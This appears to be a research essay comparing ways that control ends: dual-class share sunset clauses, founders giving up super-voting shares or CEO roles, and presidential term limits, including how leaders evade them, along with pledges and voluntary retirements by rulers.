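Minerva calls bundled extensions an emerging trend and warns that other companies may copy them. It names only these two companies, so the warning is plausible but the trend is not yet established. A separate, binding vote of independent shareholders would prevent the problem at both companies if the charter required it and the founder could not remove that requirement alone.

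### Should the law require a date?

In 2017, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that every dual-class share structure should have a time limit. A founder's special insight is most valuable when the company is young, and it becomes dated as markets change. She may also sell shares, so that she bears less of the cost of her mistakes. But she still benefits privately from control and has reason to keep her votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore concluded that investors cannot rely on founders to end the arrangement when it stops being useful.

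The Council used this argument when it asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require a seven-year limit for newly listed companies. Under the proposal, shareholders could extend the limit by up to seven years at a time if each class approved separately, with one vote per share. The Trade Desk's 2025 extension would have needed a majority of the ordinary shares under this rule and would have failed. The Council later asked Delaware's lawyers to propose a similar law. American companies can still choose whether to have a limit.

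Opponents argue that a compulsory date could end a founder's control too soon. For example, a founder whose plan takes ten years to pay off may lose control in year seven, when its costs are visible but before its benefits appear. Sharfman replied to Bebchuk and Kastiel in *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (2019). In a letter to Nasdaq, *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019), the R Street Institute argued that companies without a limit often have a good reason for leaving it out.

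Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon object to a fixed date for a different reason. In work that Petrucci summarizes, they argue that nobody can know at listing when a founder's control will stop being useful. Seven years may be too short for one company and much too long for another whose founder fails in year two. They prefer clauses tied to events, such as the founder's departure. But a founder can put off her departure indefinitely by staying in her job, which is the situation that worries Bebchuk and Kastiel most.

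Winden also argues that investors pay less for shares with fewer votes, so those who later demand equal votes are asking for something they did not buy. This is a reasonable objection to imposing a time limit on existing companies, but a weak one to the Council's proposals, which would apply only to new companies. It does not apply to enforcing a date that was in the charter when investors bought their shares.

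The evidence on company performance gives some support to a time limit but does not clearly favor seven years. Bertsch and Mahoney cite three studies in which the advantages of unequal votes disappeared after about six to nine years, six to ten years, and eleven years. The eleven-year study was an early version of the research by Kim and colleagues. Petrucci reports that this version found that innovation declined over time relative to single-class companies. In the 2026 version, companies that adopt unequal votes produce persistently more innovation, though their initial gain in value fades. The effects are strongest in industries that depend on investments specific to one company. A single deadline for every industry could therefore end some founders' control while it still increases innovation, although shareholders may not be gaining from that innovation by then.

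Berger and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company sets the terms for any extension in its charter when it lists. The charter might allow five more years if profits or market value reach a set level, or if a promised technology works. It could make the extension automatic or require a vote, and it would limit the extension's length. Courts would defer to extensions that followed these terms. They would review any other extension for fairness unless it went through the full MFW procedure.

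They argue that this would help investors judge what they are buying. At present, investors cannot tell which limits will hold, so they may discount the shares of every dual-class company. The uncertainty can also lead founders to ask for more time than they need. A founder who needs seven years may demand fifteen because she doubts that shareholders will agree to an extension later.

The paper discloses that David Berger is a partner at Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented Green in negotiating the 2020 amendment and in the lawsuit that followed. This connection is a reason to read its account of that deal carefully, but the proposal would not simply have favored Green. If the proposal had applied to The Trade Desk, the 2025 extension would have needed either terms agreed in advance or independent approval that it did not have.

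The proposal's main weakness is its choice of conditions. If a founder can extend her control whenever the company's value or profits reach a target, the expiry date will bind mainly founders whose companies do badly. Such a clause may suit investors who care mostly about returns, but it gives little assurance to anyone who wants control to pass to others because the company has become powerful.

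## Founders who give up votes or office with no rule requiring it

A founder can convert her super-voting shares into ordinary ones at any time, even if no sunset clause requires it. If every holder of the extra votes does the same, the company has unified its shares. Kim and colleagues identified about 1,150 American companies that had unequal votes at some point between 1971 and 2022. About 350 of them, or 30%, unified their shares. About 230 companies switched from equal to unequal votes, many of them in the 1980s, when hostile takeovers were common.

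The 30% figure is too high an estimate of how often founders choose to give up control. It includes companies that no founder controlled, companies whose charters required the change, and companies whose controlling shareholders owned so much stock that they stayed in charge afterwards.

### How many unifications are unforced?

*The Life Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that about 20% of dual-class companies unified their shares into one class within nine years of listing. Kim and colleagues found 30%, but the difference seems to come mostly from how long each study followed its companies. The yearly rates are similar. Kim and colleagues' companies spent a combined 9,950 years with unequal votes, which works out to about 3.5% unifying in a typical year. In the study by Cremers and colleagues, 47% of the dual-class companies had left the stock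 market by the ninth year, mostly through mergers. Allowing for these exits, the average company had unequal votes for roughly six of the nine years, and 20% over six years is a little over 3% a year.

Cremers and colleagues describe the 20% as voluntary, but it appears to include every unification in their sample, whatever prompted it. Many of the companies that unified were probably subsidiaries. According to Adams and Ferreira's review, Field and Lowry (2022) found that in about 22% of dual-class listings, a parent company had sold part of a subsidiary to the public and kept the super-voting shares. Within five years, 30% of these subsidiaries had unified, compared with 6% of similar companies without a corporate parent.

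If those rates apply generally, 100 dual-class listings would produce about seven unifications at subsidiaries and five at all other companies in the first five years. A parent that gives up its extra votes in a subsidiary may be leaving a line of business, which tells us little about whether a person would give up power. Excluding subsidiaries, the rate is a little over 1% a year. Even that probably overstates the rate of unforced unifications, because some of the remaining companies had sunset clauses and some founders were under pressure.

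Many controlling shareholders also keep a lot of power after unification. The table below shows the controlling group's average holdings at the dual-class companies that Cremers and colleagues followed. After a unification, the group's share of the votes would fall to its share of the company.

| Years since listing | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 5 | 37% | 59% |
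| 9 | 38% | 65% |

The average group would still have 38% of the votes if it unified in year nine. That is above the one-third level at which Delaware law can treat a stockholder as controlling, and it may be enough to win most shareholder votes if the other shares are spread among many holders. The hypothetical founder with 13% of the shares would lose much more voting power.

Few founders leave the company when they give up their votes. Kim and colleagues looked at the two years before and after each unification and found that a founder or member of the controlling family stepped down from top management in only 15% of cases. In the other 85%, the founder may have stayed on without the extra votes or left years earlier, or the company may never have had a founder, as with a subsidiary.

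### What a controlling shareholder gains by unifying

Cremers and colleagues attribute the rarity of unification to the same trade-off the hypothetical founder faced. In a unification, a controlling shareholder loses significant voting power and private benefits, but she receives only her own portion of any increase in the company's value.

Controlling groups tend to sell shares or suffer dilution as a company ages, so unifying the share classes becomes less attractive to them. In a later version of the same study, Adams and Ferreira report that the yearly rate of unification peaks four to six years after listing and then falls. Shrinking stakes explain the fall but not why so few companies unify in their first three years, when the controlling group's stake is largest.

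The other shareholders could pay a founder for her votes, but often not through a sale of the company. Aran and Pollman (2023), in *Ousted*, note that many dual-class charters guarantee every shareholder the same price per share if someone buys the company. Bauguess and colleagues (also reviewed by Adams and Ferreira) studied companies that had switched to unequal votes. About half were later acquired, and in every takeover the buyer paid the same price for both classes. A founder who sells on these terms gets nothing extra for giving up control.

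Investors react best when older companies unify their share classes. Kim and colleagues measured share prices over the seven trading days around 61 announcements. Returns were 5.2 percentage points higher at companies that had been public for more than 12 years than at younger ones. Adams and Ferreira report that in an early version of the study, prices rose by 4.4% at older companies and did not change at younger ones. Shareholders therefore seem to gain most when long-established controllers give up their votes, but these controllers have the least reason to do so.

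The longer-run results are less favorable to unification. Compared with companies that kept unequal votes, companies that unified lost value at first and recovered after about five years. Their patents also attracted persistently fewer citations. This is some evidence that a founder's control helps a company innovate, at least while the company is young.

### Lyft's conversion in 2025

When the ride-hailing company Lyft listed in 2019, its co-founders, Logan Green and John Zimmer, had 20 votes per share and about 48% of the votes between them. No sunset clause set an end to their extra votes. As Aran and colleagues recount, the Council of Institutional Investors warned that the two founders could govern "as supreme monarchs in perpetuity", and Bebchuk and Kastiel wrote that their control could last for five or six decades.

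Lyft's super-voting share structure lasted about six years. Green stepped down as chief executive in 2023 and became chair, and the company hired an outsider, David Risher, to replace him. On August 14, 2025, both founders left the board, and they converted all of their super-voting shares the next day. Jenkins reports that this cut their share of the votes from 30% to under 2%.

The conversion passes two of the tests for a real handover. The votes went to shareholders whom the founders do not appoint and cannot overrule, and the founders cannot easily get the votes back. To restore the founders' 20 votes per share, Lyft would have to reduce the voting rights of its existing shareholders, which American stock exchanges have barred listed companies from doing since 1994.

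It is less clear how much control the founders still had. Their 30% was well short of a majority and just below Delaware's one-third threshold, but it would have given them strong influence over any contested election.

The conversion reduced the founders' share of the votes by about 28 percentage points. They had already lost 18 points since 2019, and that smaller loss may have mattered more for control because it took them from almost half of the votes to less than a third.

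The founders' motives are also uncertain. The company called the change the "successful completion of a two-year transition plan", but it might have used the same words if investors had demanded it. Lyft's shares rose by more than 8% the day after the announcement, which covered both the conversion and the founders' departure from the board. The founders owned about 2% of the company, so they received about 2% of that gain. They had already left management and could not win a vote alone, so their extra votes may no longer have mattered much to them. Lyft is good evidence that founders sometimes complete a departure they have begun, but weaker evidence that a founder in full control will give up that control.

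### Trading control for money and people

Many founders give up control long before their companies go public, because they need investors and skilled colleagues who want a say in return. Wasserman calls this the "control dilemma" in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017). For example, Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five board seats in exchange for two large rounds of funding. When the company needed more money, the board replaced him as chief executive. His successor sold Wily for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could not have achieved this himself, but he deeply regretted the decisions that had let the board replace him.

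Cirne chose to give up control of the board and was then forced out of his job. A founder who agrees to share control may therefore not be agreeing to everything that follows. Unlike Cirne, the founder of Steria, a French computer services company, refused outside investors and remained chief executive, but his company grew much more slowly.

Wasserman tested the trade-off on 6,130 American startups, using data collected between 2005 and 2012. He counted two levels of founder control, holding the chief executive's job and controlling the board. Each level was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. If the reductions compound, a startup worth $10 million without founder control would be worth $6.1 million to $6.9 million with both levels. The association was strongest among startups at least three years old.

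This does not prove that founders reduce the value of their companies by staying. Investors may take control mainly of startups that already look promising, while founders of weaker ones keep control because nobody wants to buy it from them. Wasserman partly addressed this by comparing the same startup at different times when it appeared in the data more than once. That removes the effect of permanent differences between companies, but it doesn't rule out that a startup's prospects improved just before investors arrived.

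By the time a company goes public, its founder has often left the job of chief executive. Aran and colleagues cite an older study of venture-backed companies that went public, in which only 41% still had a founder in that role.

Founders give up less control when they need less from others or can get it on better terms. Adams and Ferreira review work by Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), who found that founders were more likely to control a newly listed company when private capital was plentiful. Cloud computing seems to have had a similar effect after 2006, because software startups no longer had to raise as much money for their own computers. Much of the control that founders give up early on is therefore exchanged for resources.

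### Leaving the job and keeping the votes

Chief executives should last longer at dual-class companies if extra votes let founders stay in charge as long as they like. Aran and colleagues compared 79 dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with 158 similar single-class companies, all backed by venture capital. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the listing at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at single-class companies.

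The difference came from sales of companies. By July 2025, a sale or delisting had ended the chief executive's tenure at 32% of the single-class companies and 16% of the dual-class ones. Resignations and dismissals unrelated to a sale were about equally common in the two groups, at 39% and 38%.

Adams and Ferreira reached a similar result with a broader sample that included 466 dual-class companies. They estimated how long a chief executive could expect to serve during the first ten years after a company's listing, allowing for those still in the job. The estimates were 6.24 years at dual-class companies and 6.53 at single-class ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among founders, the difference was only seven weeks. Founders served 1.12 years longer than other chief executives, so being a founder seems to matter more for tenure than having extra votes.

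But these findings are about leaving office, which a founder can do without giving up control. In December 2019, Larry Page resigned as chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Sergey Brin resigned as its president. A dataset of chief executives would record Page's departure as an ordinary change of leadership. Yet the two founders stayed on the board and kept super-voting shares that together gave them just over half the votes. They could still choose the directors, who could replace the new chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

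Only 11 of the 79 chief executives at dual-class companies in the turnover study held a majority of the votes just after listing. On average they held 25.6%, while venture capital investors together held 37%. The study shows that extra votes often fail to protect a chief executive's job, but it includes few chief executives who couldn't be outvoted.

Aran and colleagues also studied chief executives who left for reasons other than the sale of the company. Those at dual-class companies held an average of 36.1% of the votes when they stepped down, compared with 6.1% at single-class companies. The first row of the table below is calculated from their other figures.

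| Outcome by July 2025 | Dual-class (31 people) | Single-class (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the company at once | 10 (32%) | 27 (42%) |
| Kept another role, then left | 6 (19%) | 27 (42%) |
| Still an officer or director | 11 (35%) | 7 (11%) |
| Returned as chief executive | 4 (13%) | 4 (6%) |

Almost half of the former chief executives at dual-class companies were still officers or directors or had returned as chief executive, compared with 17% at single-class companies. Sixteen of the 31 became chair of the board when they stepped down. Whether founders seem to leave early or stay long can therefore depend on the measure used. In the later version of their study, Cremers and colleagues found that nearly 88% of dual-class companies run by founders still had the founder in a leading role eight years after listing. They counted chairs and directors as leaders and treated a founder who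 stayed until the company was sold as having stayed throughout.

Dual-class companies may also be sold less often because their founders want to keep control. Aran and colleagues point out that a founder who sells the company loses her extra votes, while one who hires a new chief executive keeps them. She may therefore resist a buyer but accept a successor. Alternatively, founders who expect to sell may not bother to set up unequal votes.

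### How founders lose the job despite their votes

Aran and Pollman list the pressures that can force out a founder who has enough votes to stay: poor performance, shortage of money, legal trouble, pressure from employees and the public, and personal difficulties. These don't take away her votes, but they lower S, the value of staying in the earlier inequality, until she prefers to leave.

Money is probably the most powerful of these pressures. A founder can replace a hostile board, but she cannot make investors fund a failing company. If they will invest only if the company has a new chief executive, she must either give up the job or risk the company. She may also have a financial reason to leave, because most of her wealth is often in the company's shares, and their price may recover if she goes.

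The turnover data fit this account. At both dual-class and single-class companies, chief executives had an 18% to 19% chance of leaving in the year after the company's shares performed in the worst fifth of the sample, compared with 4% to 5% after a year in the best fifth. Using Jenter and Lewellen's method, Aran and colleagues estimated that poor performance caused 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones. The sample is too small to tell whether the true figures differ, because the margin of error on the seven-point gap runs from 46 points in one direction to 56 in the other.

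The founders of Peloton, Blue Apron and Pinterest all lost the chief executive's job while holding super-voting shares. As at Lyft, they typically left the board only later. So super-voting shares don't fully protect a founder's position, but the pressure to leave depends heavily on the company doing badly. A founder whose company is profitable and needs no outside money has much less to fear from investors, and Aran and Pollman accept that some founders stay in charge despite strong pressure.

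A founder who keeps her votes may also be able to return once the pressure has passed. Four of the 31 former chief executives at dual-class companies returned (13%), compared with 6% at single-class companies. These numbers are too small to show that extra votes make a return more likely. Founders can also return without them, as Steve Jobs did in 1997, when Apple bought his new business 12 years after forcing him out. But Jobs needed the approval of Apple's board, while a founder with a majority of the votes can replace a board that opposes her return.

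Other founders start again elsewhere and keep more control. Seven of the 31 founded a new company. After Wily, Cirne founded another software company, New Relic, without a co-founder. He funded it himself for as long as he could and made sure he kept control of the board and the chief executive's job, even if that made the company less valuable.

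## Presidential term limits and personal pledges to leave

A president's term limit, like a founder's sunset clause, sets in advance when someone's control ends, and it can fail if that person becomes powerful enough to change it. There is much more evidence about term limits, because hundreds of presidents have reached them. Most limits allow one or two terms of four to seven years. Some then bar the president from office for life, while others allow a return after at least one term out of office.

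### How often presidents overstay

*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) compares the term limits on 644 heads of state since 1875 with the time each one served. It counts a leader as overstaying if he remained beyond the limit that applied when he took office, even if he had since lawfully amended the constitution.

Of the 644 leaders, 292 left before their time was up, many because they lost an election or were removed in a coup. The other 352 lasted long enough to face the choice of whether to leave. Of these, 89 (25%) tried to stay and 71 (20%) succeeded. Among leaders who took office in a democracy, 15 of 160 (9%) overstayed, compared with 56 of 192 (29%) elsewhere. The threshold for counting as a democracy was low, so the 9% includes leaders of new and fragile democracies.

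Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied more recent cases in greater detail. They identified 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and August 2018 when a president's final term was due to expire. A president who extended his limit and then reached the new one, such as Álvaro Uribe of Colombia, counts twice. They counted an attempt to stay if the president took a formal step, such as proposing an amendment, or less formal steps that caused serious unrest. They did not count jokes or ideas that only his supporters promoted.

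They found 60 attempts to stay past the limit, of which 40 succeeded. In their summary, about a third of the presidents who reached their limit tried to stay and about two-thirds of those succeeded, which implies that 22% overstayed. But 60 of 234 is only 26%, and 40 of 234 is 17%. The one-third figure would need a denominator of about 180, which they do not explain. *Constitutional End Games*, by the law professors Dixon and Landau (2020), puts the attempt rate in the same study at roughly 25%.

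Even 17% is slightly too high, because some of the 40 successes did not keep a president in power. A court allowed Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal to run again in 2012, but he lost the election. In Costa Rica, a court ruling helped a former president rather than the sitting one. Without these two cases, the rate is 16%. The two studies suggest that between one in six and one in five presidents who reach a limit stay beyond it. The risk is much higher outside the strongest democracies, where Versteeg and colleagues found that about half of presidents tried to stay.

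These rates understate the effect of overstaying, because a president who abolishes his limit never reaches another one. Suppose three presidents in one country each leave on time after ten years, while a president in another country scraps the limit after ten years and rules for twenty more. A quarter of the expiries led to an overstay, but a president was overstaying for 20 of the 60 years, or a third of the time.

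The other 80% or so did not all give up power voluntarily. Some tried to stay and failed, and others saw that they had no chance. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but did not try because he knew it would not work.

Overstaying also seems risky. Among the leaders in the longer study who had left office by the time it was published, 20 of 53 overstayers (38%) lost power through a coup or other irregular means, compared with 21 of 259 who left on time (8%). Part of this gap is probably because overstaying is more common in countries with weak institutions, where coups are also more common.

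### Five ways around a limit

None of the presidents in the more recent study openly ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues suggest this is because term limits are unusually clear. A government that violates the right to free speech can dispute what the right means, but anyone can count how many terms a president has served. Presidents therefore look for a method that appears lawful. The table shows the main method in each of the 60 attempts, with percentages calculated from the study's counts.

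| Main method | Attempts | Share of all attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 67% | 25 (63%) |
| A court ruling | 6 | 10% | 5 (83%) |
| A loyal placeholder | 6 | 10% | 2 (33%) |
| A new constitution that resets the count | 5 | 8% | 5 (100%) |
| A delayed election | 3 | 5% | 3 (100%) |

Amending a constitutional term limit usually requires a supermajority in parliament, a referendum or both. In Rwanda in 2015, 3.6 million people signed petitions asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again. Parliament approved an amendment by the required three-quarters majority, and 98% of voters supported it in a referendum. The amendment gave Kagame one more seven-year term, then applied a new limit of two five-year terms to him and his successors, without counting his earlier years. He could therefore stay until 2034.

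All 16 amendments classed as abolishing presidential term limits passed, but 11 of the 15 that would have added a single term failed. This is probably because only very powerful presidents try to abolish limits, while weaker ones ask for one more term. The count of 16 also appears to omit a failed attempt in Malawi, where a 2002 proposal to abolish the limit fell three votes short and the president then asked for one more term.

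A president may also be able to get around a term limit without abolishing it, by replacing the whole constitution and arguing that terms served under the old one no longer count. Omar al-Bashir had ruled Sudan for 16 years when a new constitution took effect in 2005 with a limit of two five-year terms, and his first term under it began in 2010. This method has always gotten the president onto the ballot, but it is rare because an assembly that can rewrite everything is hard to control. For example, after Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe, the country adopted its first term limits.

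The third method is to ask a court to remove the limit on the grounds that it conflicts with a more important right, such as the right to take part in politics on equal terms. In 2009, Nicaragua's Supreme Court ruled that the limit treated presidents unfairly because legislators did not face one. Bolivia's constitutional court made a similar argument in 2017. It also concluded that the constitution's drafters had not really wanted term limits, although they had put them in four articles. The president needs only a few cooperative judges, so he can avoid a public campaign he might lose.

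A president can also rule through a placeholder, as Rafael Trujillo did in the Dominican Republic. Vladimir Putin reached his term limit in 2008, became prime minister under Dmitry Medvedev and returned as president in 2012. Putin's approach is hard to copy because a placeholder gains real power once in office and may stop obeying. The placeholder also has to win the election first. In Kenya in 2002, Daniel arap Moi chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta to run because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior members of the ruling party defected to the opposition, which won.

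The study counts a succession as an evasion only if people widely saw the new president as easy to control, so it probably misses cases where a former president quietly keeps influence over a successor who seems independent.

Finally, a president can postpone the election. He needs a plausible excuse, usually real instability, and the delay rarely lasts more than a couple of years. The main exception is Angola after its long civil war, where José Eduardo dos Santos was due to leave in 2002 but stayed in office without a new presidential election until 2012.

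Ginsburg and colleagues found that leaders who amended the constitution to stay in office typically gained about four years, compared with six for those who replaced it and ten for those who suspended it. An amendment may do less damage because it often grants only one more term and leaves other limits on the president in place.

### Who stops a president who wants to stay

Public resistance defeated 12 of the 15 failed amendments in the study by Versteeg and colleagues. The president's own party blocked two, in Zambia and Nigeria, and a court blocked one, in Colombia.

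A proposed amendment gives scattered opponents something to organize around at the same time. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had the support of his own party and of two former presidents from other parties who also wanted to run again. The Senate approved the amendment, but another party, journalists' associations and the Catholic Church opposed it, and protesters set fire to the Congress building. Cartes withdrew, announcing his decision first in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción. Apparent public support can also mislead a president in countries where people are afraid to criticize him, so he may discover the opposition only after he has proposed the amendment.

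Colombia's Constitutional Court allowed Uribe to run for a second term but stopped him from seeking a third in 2010. The judges found procedural faults and held that a third term would amount to replacing the constitution. Uribe accepted the ruling, although some reports put his approval rating at 90%.

Niger's constitutional court had less success when it ruled against President Mamadou Tandja's plan to stay beyond 2009. Tandja dismissed the judges, appointed new ones and held his referendum anyway. He stayed in office until soldiers overthrew him in February 2010.

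Judges often cannot stop a president who controls their appointments or can threaten them. Bolivians elect the judges of their constitutional court, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of a legislature that the president's party dominated. In Burundi, the constitutional court's vice president fled the country, citing death threats, shortly before the court let Pierre Nkurunziza run for a third term. A court may also have no legal reason to object to an amendment passed by the correct procedure. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful evasions of term limits.

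However, these figures may understate the effect of courts, because they cover only presidents who tried to stay. A president who expects independent judges to stop him may not try, so a court that deters every attempt would not appear in the data. The same is true of a strong party or an electorate known for protesting.

Enforcing a limit once may make it easier to enforce again. Ginsburg and colleagues point to Costa Rica, where mass protests stopped a president from overstaying in 1889 and only one leader overstayed afterwards. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos escaped his limit by declaring martial law and replacing the constitution, and a popular uprising removed him in 1986. From then until the study was published, the country resisted every attempt to extend a president's time in office. These are only two cases, but later presidents in both countries had good reason to expect resistance.

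### Where limits held and failed in Africa

Some of the clearest contrasts are in Africa, where several presidents tried similar methods and got different results. The table below compares six of the attempts that Versteeg and colleagues describe.

| Country | Public opposition | Splits among the powerful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia, 2001 | Major public controversy | The ruling party turned against the president | He withdrew his support for the amendment |
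| Malawi, 2002–2003 | Students, churches, businesses and foreign donors | Eight of the ruling party's legislators voted against the first amendment | Both amendments failed |
| Burkina Faso, 2014 | Tens of thousands of protesters | Allies formed a new party, and the army intervened | The president resigned |
| Cameroon, 2008 | Riots, with dozens of deaths | Little sign of a split in the ruling party | Parliament abolished the limit |
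| Rwanda, 2015 | Almost none | None visible | Voters approved the extension |
| Burundi, 2015 | Deadly protests | A coup attempt failed | The president stayed |

Versteeg and colleagues emphasize public resistance, but Cameroon and Burundi also had serious protests and their presidents stayed. In the three countries where the limit held, the president also lost important allies. Protests may work partly by convincing those allies that he is no longer worth supporting. The comparison cannot prove this, because politicians may abandon a president for the same reasons that people protest.

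Voting rules also mattered. Malawi's ruling party lacked the two-thirds of parliament it needed, so the president needed votes from other parties, and the eight rebels in his own were enough to defeat him. Cameroon's president had a majority large enough to ignore a boycott.

Events since the study ended have also been mixed. Kagame won another term in 2024, and Paul Biya of Cameroon won his eighth in 2025, at the age of 92. Alassane Ouattara of Ivory Coast won third and fourth terms after arguing that a new constitution had reset his term count. Alpha Condé of Guinea used the same argument to win a third term in 2020, but soldiers overthrew him the next year.

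Senegal's term limit held. Macky Sall had defeated Wade in 2012 after promising to respect a two-term limit. Near the end of his second term, he postponed the election due in February 2024. The Constitutional Council ruled the delay unlawful, the country voted in March, and Sall left in April. This case is an exception to the pattern of courts failing to stop presidents, and it shows that postponing an election does not always keep a president in power.

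### How leaders who erode democracy leave office

Term limits have also removed leaders who were weakening other checks on their power. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) identifies 27 cases across 22 countries since 1999 in which an elected leader eroded democracy. In 20 of these, the leader left without turning the country into a full autocracy. Six of these leaders lost elections, most recently Viktor Orbán of Hungary in April 2026, and six more left because of term limits. The rest left because of protests, pressure from their own parties or other causes.

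Term limits explain 30% of the exits, or 22% of all 27 cases. This is encouraging, since these leaders had already shown they were willing to weaken democratic institutions. But they governed for nine years on average, long enough to do a lot of damage.

Some of the six may also have accepted the limit because they expected to keep their influence. Corrales and Stokes write that Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico was persuaded to respect his limit because a chosen ally from his party would succeed him. Rafael Correa of Ecuador faced pressure from party leaders who feared he would lose if he sought a fourth term. He stepped aside in 2017, and his successor unexpectedly began to restore democratic institutions. A president who agrees to leave because he trusts his successor may therefore give up more control than he intended.

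### Would a weaker limit be obeyed more often?

A lifetime ban on further terms gives a president little reason to cooperate once his last term is ending. Dixon and Landau call this the "end game" problem. If he obeys, he is certain to lose power, but his reputation may not improve. Dixon and Landau propose banning only consecutive terms, so that he has to leave but can run again later.

The chance to return later raises the value of leaving in the earlier inequality. Suppose a president values permanent retirement at 50, and trying to stay at 60 after allowing for the risk of failure. Under a lifetime ban, he tries to stay. If he could return later, and thinks he has a 25% chance of winning another term that would add 60 to the value of his retirement, leaving is worth 50 + 0.25 × 60 = 65, so he prefers to obey the limit.

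The time away could also make the next election fairer. The president would no longer control state money or state media. Other politicians in his party could build their own support, and voters might discover that the country runs well without him.

The proposal's main weakness is that a president who expects to return has a strong reason to control his successor. Russia's limit banned only consecutive terms when Putin installed Medvedev. Dixon and Landau acknowledge this problem and suggest giving former presidents nonpartisan roles and preventing them from ruling through relatives or close associates. But a country that could enforce such rules against a powerful former president might also be able to enforce a lifetime ban.

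Even a weaker limit does not always satisfy an ambitious president. Nicaragua let presidents return for a second term after five years away, and Daniel Ortega had already done so when the court removed his limit. Leaders may well obey bans on consecutive terms more often than lifetime bans, but partly because they give up less by obeying. For anyone who wants control to pass permanently to others, a lifetime ban that leaders obey less often may be more useful than a temporary ban that they usually obey.

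Making a limit stricter can also backfire. Dixon and Landau warn that a president who cannot amend the constitution may look for another way to stay in power, such as taking control of the courts. Honduras allowed a single four-year term and barred from public office anyone who proposed changing this limit. In 2009, its army removed President Manuel Zelaya, whom opponents suspected of trying to extend his rule. Less than six years later, the Honduran Supreme Court abolished the limit.

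The rules for counting votes in parliament may also affect whether leaders obey term limits. *Legalistic autocrats: How legislative rules shape term-limit compliance and evasion* (2025) compares joint voting, in which both chambers vote as one body, with split voting, in which each chamber votes separately. It covers countries that became democracies in the wave that began in the 1970s. The choice could have mattered in the Philippines in 2009, when the House of Representatives, which had 278 members, pushed for joint voting with the 23-member Senate on constitutional changes. Even a three-quarters majority of all 301 members was 226 votes, so the House could have passed an amendment without a single senator. Under split voting, the Senate could have blocked it.

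A different safeguard is to apply any change to a term limit only to future presidents. Ginsburg and colleagues note that Bolivia's 1880 constitution had such a rule. A president could still argue for longer terms if he believed they were good for the country, but he would not benefit from them himself. The rule would target the conflict of interest that a founder also has when she votes to extend her own super-voting shares. A president might still try to remove the rule first, so it would need at least as much protection as the term limit.

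### Promises without a rule

In late 2008, Evo Morales of Bolivia needed his opponents to let a vote on a new constitution go ahead, so he personally promised to stand down in 2014 if he won the 2009 election. His opponents allowed the vote, and the new constitution permitted two consecutive terms.

In 2013, the constitutional court ruled that Morales's term from before the new constitution did not count toward the term limit, and he ran again in 2014. Voters narrowly rejected his request for another term in 2016, but the court removed the limit the following year. He ran in 2019 and lost power in the crisis that followed the election.

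Morales's opponents faced the problem Acemoglu describes in deals with rulers. They could block the new constitution before the vote, but once they allowed it, they depended on a promise that no court would enforce. The promise also required nothing of Morales for more than five years, until he had to leave.

Politicians in stable democracies make such promises too. In the early 1990s, voters in many American states approved term limits for their members of Congress. The Supreme Court struck these limits down in 1995, leaving only the personal pledges some candidates had made.

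George Nethercutt of Washington State defeated the Speaker of the House in 1994 after pledging to serve no more than three terms. He broke the pledge by running for a fourth in 2000. Supporters of term limits campaigned against him, but he won that election and the next one. Tom Coburn of Oklahoma and Mark Sanford of South Carolina kept their own three-term pledges and left the House in January 2001. Within four years, voters had elected Coburn to the Senate and Sanford as governor.

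Three well-known politicians are too few to show how often such pledges are kept. But their careers show that a politician can break a pledge and still hold his seat, or honor it and continue his career. Voters may dislike a broken promise but still prefer that politician to the alternative.

A term limit and a pledge also differ in what happens if nobody acts. A president who reaches a term limit has to leave unless he changes or gets around the limit, and either attempt gives others a chance to stop him. In Malawi, the president needed the votes of two-thirds of parliament to change the limit. To break his pledge, Nethercutt only needed to run again, and his opponents then had to persuade a majority of voters to remove him.

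## Rulers who left office with no rule forcing them

Some rulers retire even though they could hold power until they die, either because no term limit applies to them or because they are strong enough to ignore one. Their choice resembles keeping a promise that no court enforces, so these cases are the most direct evidence of how often people in full control give it up. Voluntary retirements make up about 4% to 17% of dictators' exits, depending on what counts as voluntary.

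### What the datasets count as voluntary

Of the 2,853 departures that Goemans and colleagues recorded, about 69% were regular exits. That category also includes election defeats and term limits, which are routine in the democracies in the dataset, so 69% is only an upper limit on the share of rulers who left with no rule forcing them. The dataset separately records the 60 leaders who retired because of ill health.

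Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* counts the dictators who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This leaves out most voluntary exits, since a dictator who retires through his country's official succession procedure is not counted. Among the 303 whose exit was clear, regime insiders removed 205 (68%) and popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The figures are still useful for judging resignations. Because the main threat to a dictator comes from his own allies, he may resign to avoid a coup while outsiders see no sign of trouble.

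The American Foreign Policy Council lists 126 authoritarian rulers of countries with at least 10 million people. By 2019, 111 of them had lost power. Of those, 19 (17%) had retired voluntarily, 55 had been forced out, 24 had died of natural causes and 13 had been killed. When a ruler resigned around an election, the researchers judged whether he had given up power willingly or had no other choice.

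Many of the 19 rulers had less choice than this label suggests. Voters had defeated Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia, and Reynaldo Bignone of Argentina called elections after protests. Wojciech Jaruzelski gave up the Polish presidency after communist rule had collapsed, and Kriangsak Chamanan of Thailand resigned to avoid a vote of no confidence. The table removes these and other doubtful cases step by step.

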